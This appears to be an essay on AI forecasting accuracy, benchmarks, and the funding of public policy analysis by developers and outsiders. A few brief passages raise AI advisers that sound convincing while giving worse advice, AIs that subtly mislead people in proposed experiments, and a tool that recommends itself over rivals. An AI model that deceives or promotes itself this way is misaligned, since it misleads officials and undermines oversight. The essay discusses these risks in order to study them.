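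In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system built by the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A system from a rival start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a superforecaster, meaning a person with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 5–10%. They could all be wrong, but FutureSearch's forecast was much cheaper and faster than forecasts from human superforecasters can be. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that those can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

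Finnveden partly accepted this objection in his 2024 Forethought essay, where he advised people who wanted to improve AI's judgement to avoid work that others would soon overtake. One risk was what AI researchers call the bitter lesson: methods that exploit more compute tend to beat methods built on human expertise. A set of steps for forecasting wars may be useless once a new model reasons better without it. The other risk was duplicating work that companies had huge incentives to do anyway, such as training agents to handle longer tasks. He preferred having AI write its own forecasting questions, because that gets easier as compute grows. He also wanted experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth when they can't check the answer.

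Forethought later gave reasons why forecasting tools in particular may not need charitable funding. Investors are probably already willing to fund them, and a good tool can build a track record that anyone can check, which should help it win users.

### How well does AI forecast?

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. AIs also came second and fifth. Metaculus is a platform where people and AI systems forecast events, and hundreds of entrants answered questions such as what Brent crude would cost and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Alexander reported that Metaculus's forecasters had put the chance of an AI win at 15% that summer.

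One cup is a small sample of about fifty questions, and luck matters so much that only two people and two AIs from the spring's top ten were also in the top ten midway through the summer. Entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters more directly. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters. If it was, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 41% of the time. This result doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, and the institute noted that the margins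 of error were wide.

ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from data series such as share prices, and takes others from prediction markets and similar platforms. The market questions often concern one-off events, so they are closer to what a ministry would ask. In April the superforecasters still led on the market questions, scoring 80.3 to the nearest AI's 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi's system had overtaken them.

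Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute because it sells superforecasters' services, but it makes a fair objection in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters in the comparison last made predictions in 2024, so FRI has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. FRI admits that this estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

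The market questions also come with the market's current price, which a forecaster can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the prices they had received. By 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A ministry asking about a new retraining scheme would usually have no price to offer, so these scores may overstate how well an AI would answer the ministry's question.

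Professional forecasters also beat the AIs in a tournament that ran from January to April, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven earlier analyses, found that none of the claims of parity had ruled out both luck and leakage. Leakage happens when researchers test an AI on past events and its web search returns a page that reveals the answer. In one such test, an AI narrowly beat the superforecasters' median, but leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. Tournaments about future events avoid leakage, so the summer's results are more convincing. The best AIs now seem to be about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months.

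### From short forecasts to policy advice

Governments often need conditional forecasts, such as what unemployment would be if a ministry adopted a particular retraining scheme. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that FRI tested AI on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and expected it to improve gradually.

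Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell the ministry what its policy would do. Suppose an AI predicts that cyberattacks will be more common next year if the government passes a licensing rule. That forecast could be right even if the rule causes no attacks, because governments are more likely to pass such rules when attacks are already rising. To isolate the rule's effect, the AI could compare worlds that differ only in whether the rule passes. With ten other yes-or-no factors, it would have to consider 1,024 combinations, which is feasible for AI but impractical for a human team. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though no studies have shown how well it works.

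FRI is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what changes as a result, which is impossible with a real country. The game is much simpler than a labour market, but the tests may show how much less accurate AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In early summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which may work badly when capabilities keep growing with compute. Some experts instead blame a single run of bad luck, since different AI abilities tend to advance together. If the first explanation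 is right, hired forecasters will be least reliable on one of the subjects where governments most need warning.

Forecasts over many years are harder to test. Sempere (2023) pointed out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that habits that help with short-range forecasts, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think, may hurt long-range ones. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that people still had an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, though good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

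Researchers could speed up the test by training a model only on old text. A capable model that had seen nothing from the last thirty years could forecast those years, and researchers could score its forecasts at once. Finnveden wanted people to start early because this was surprisingly difficult. Websites change old articles, so dates are unreliable. A developer also has to decide before a big training run begins to train on data in date order. Outsiders can try the method on small models, but they would need a developer's help or a lot of money to try it on a large one.

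### Five bottlenecks

Forethought says the main obstacle to building tools that help people find out what is true changes over time. Until about two years ago, AI models weren't good enough. Many useful tools could now run on existing models, but nobody has put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over more research and development, people with large compute budgets will be able to have AI do much of that work. The main obstacles will then be getting enough compute, getting the right people to trust the tools, and finding ways to check the answers.

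Outsiders have shown they can make up for the shortage of development effort, at least in short-range forecasting. Jeffrey Liang, the hobbyist whose AI won the Metaculus Cup, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hobbyists also built seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that when everyone uses the most advanced models, the software around the model makes a much larger difference. This software, called scaffolding, controls how the model searches, when it uses helper agents and how it combines their answers.

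The advantage from better scaffolding doesn't last. Alexander thinks ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind specialised forecasters, so an outsider must keep improving its scaffolding to stay ahead. An outsider that can wait six months could get a similar forecast from a standard chatbot.

Compute is a bigger problem for serious research than for single forecasts. Anthropic's safety experiment cost $22 per agent-hour, and at that rate a nonprofit with $10 million could buy about 455,000 agent-hours. If automated AI research made each hour four times as valuable to developers, and prices rose to match, the same money would buy only about 114,000. Prices may not rise like this during a surplus of chips, and better software can make each agent cheaper to run. The nonprofit could also buy its own chips in advance, which Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #190* can be much cheaper than renting.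 But it could run only open models on them, because developers don't share the weights of their closed models.

Outsiders may find it easier to earn trust. A developer that builds a policy adviser makes thousands of small design decisions, and Forethought worries that commercial or political interests could influence them. It thinks few organisations have both plenty of money and incentives that match the public good. As a compromise, poorer organisations with better incentives could publicly test developers' tools, which should cost less than building their own. For example, a union could trust a developer's jobs forecaster more if an independent institute had scored the tool's last thousand forecasts.

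An early tool could also win trust it doesn't deserve. If a mediocre policy-advice tool becomes the standard one, it may recommend itself over better rivals, and officials may never try the others. Outsiders who want to prevent this have a reason to publish their methods and allow audits even while their tools are still weak.

Neither developers nor outsiders have worked out how to check answers to questions such as which of two treaties would be safer. Forethought still expects most tools to become fairly useful by relying on the model's generally sensible judgement. Making them excellent is harder, because a company could train an AI adviser to sound convincing without noticing that its advice had got worse. Finnveden proposed using forecasts that resolve within a year to test whether people notice when some AIs subtly try to mislead them. Outsiders could run such experiments with rented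 models.

### Who supplies public analysis now?

Several kinds of organisation already do this work. Forecasting institutes such as FRI measure how accurately people and AIs forecast. Evaluators such as METR test models and study how fast AI is developing. Think tanks such as the Institute for Progress recommend policies. Governments also fund institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

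The published sums for outside forecasting are small. Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, offers $175,000 a year in prizes for its AI tournaments (Metaculus, 2026). That is enough to attract hobbyists like Liang, but not to employ a research team on a five-year study of clerical work. Philanthropists pay for some of the rest. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, funded FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5–20 million for helping AI companies inspect each other, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. Inspection could give outsiders better evidence for their forecasts, though it isn't strategic analysis.

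A foundation doesn't face most of the incentives that discourage developers from funding this analysis. It can count benefits to the public as a reason to spend, it loses nothing when a regulator uses its study, and it isn't racing to build a model. But it has many other causes to choose from, and it may hope that another foundation will pay. In the worked example, the optimal spending is $100 million. If outside funders spent $25 million, society would still gain two dollars from the next dollar spent on analysis.

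Public forecasting has also lacked labour and a way to direct it to useful questions. Platforms that rely on mostly unpaid forecasters get a few hours' thought on each question, but a hard policy question needs a research project. Markets with real money attract more effort, but it goes to whatever people want to bet on. Bettors also have little reason to explain their forecasts, since doing so helps their competitors.

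AI could largely solve the labour shortage, but the work could still go to the wrong questions. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and a ministry's research grant would struggle to match that. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder says hedge funds are the quickest buyers. Start-ups do serve public customers too. Mantic, for example, has worked for the British government, according to the same report. Start-ups may look for more public customers as easy profits disappear, which Alexander says has already begun on Kalshi.

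Some forecasting systems can write their own questions, but questions that are easy to score may be of little use. *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us* argues that forecasting is good at answering questions and testing hypotheses, but that deciding what matters is a different kind of work. An AI could generate and answer ten thousand questions about unemployment without covering whether a town's only large employer was about to close. A foundation might achieve more by paying two people to work inside a labour ministry and learn what its officials have to decide than by paying for another million forecasts.

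Officials also have to use the answers. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues that AI could soon do good strategic analysis but that few groups are trying, partly because few people care about accurate intellectual work. Major decisions often go wrong because of stubbornness or conflicts of interest, and somebody has usually recommended the right choice already. If so, some of the analysis that developers fail to provide would have changed nothing, and society should spend less on it than it might seem.

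Even enthusiasts may reject an unwelcome forecast. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, verified by cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He still hoped for the treaty because he thought the question was unlike those the forecasters had proved themselves on. His response was reasonable, but a minister could say the same about almost any important forecast.

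### What outsiders can't rent

Outsiders can rent only the models that developers choose to offer. If a developer's unreleased models are much better at forecasting, an outside institute can't catch up through effort or scaffolding. Finnveden thought outside projects could still be worthwhile if they first showed companies and governments what was possible.

Outsiders also lack developers' private data. This matters most for questions about AI development, such as how much research Claude now leads or what is slowing progress. It matters less for comparing retraining schemes, where a labour ministry's employment records may be more useful than anything an AI company has. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions* points out that many trusted analysts of public affairs have no special access and rely on careful work with public information.

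The worked example shows why the subject of the analysis matters. Suppose an outsider's dollar achieves half as much as a developer's, because the outsider has an older model and less data. At best, the outsider could spend $50 million to produce $100 million of benefit, a net gain of $50 million. That is half of a developer's best possible net gain, but much more than the $19 million from a developer that captures 10% of the benefit and spends only $1 million. So for retraining schemes, well-funded outsiders could make developers' neglect fairly unimportant.

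Now suppose the question is how soon AI research will outrun human oversight, and each dollar the outsider spends achieves only a twentieth as much. The outsider should then spend only $5 million, for $10 million of benefit and a net gain of $5 million. More money for outsiders would help little. They would need access to the developer's data and models, which a developer that loses by publishing has reason to refuse.

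### How much does a delay matter?

Outsiders and markets may eventually fill most of the gaps that developers leave. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that market forces can outweigh the effect of a charitable project, and that automation may later make the same work very cheap. A nonprofit that builds an AI policy adviser may displace a company that would have built one, so that after a while the tools are no better than they would have been without it. But this adjustment might take "a year or two", and a short-lived improvement can still matter a great deal if it comes at a crucial time.

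If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think plausible, a one-year delay would cover about ten years of progress at the old pace. Ordinary chatbots trail specialised forecasters by six months, and even that delay would cover about five years of progress. A government could make several irreversible decisions about automated research in that time.

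Suppose a $10 million project gives a government good AI advice six months early. If no important decision comes up before everyone else has the same tools, most of the money is wasted. But if the government has to decide during those months whether to let AI systems run research without supervision, and the right choice is worth $100 billion, then advice that makes the right choice one percentage point more likely is worth $1 billion. The project would break even with only a 1% chance of such a decision arising in time.

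Nobody knows which six months will matter, and a tool designed for today's models may be obsolete by then. Forethought therefore favours quick improvements and work that remains useful when models change, such as collecting good datasets. Automation will also be slow to replace tasks that take human time. For example, a ministry could start recording now how experienced officials weigh evidence and what they later regret, and an AI adviser could learn from those records in 2028. If the ministry waited until the adviser was ready, it would be missing two years of records that extra compute couldn't replace.
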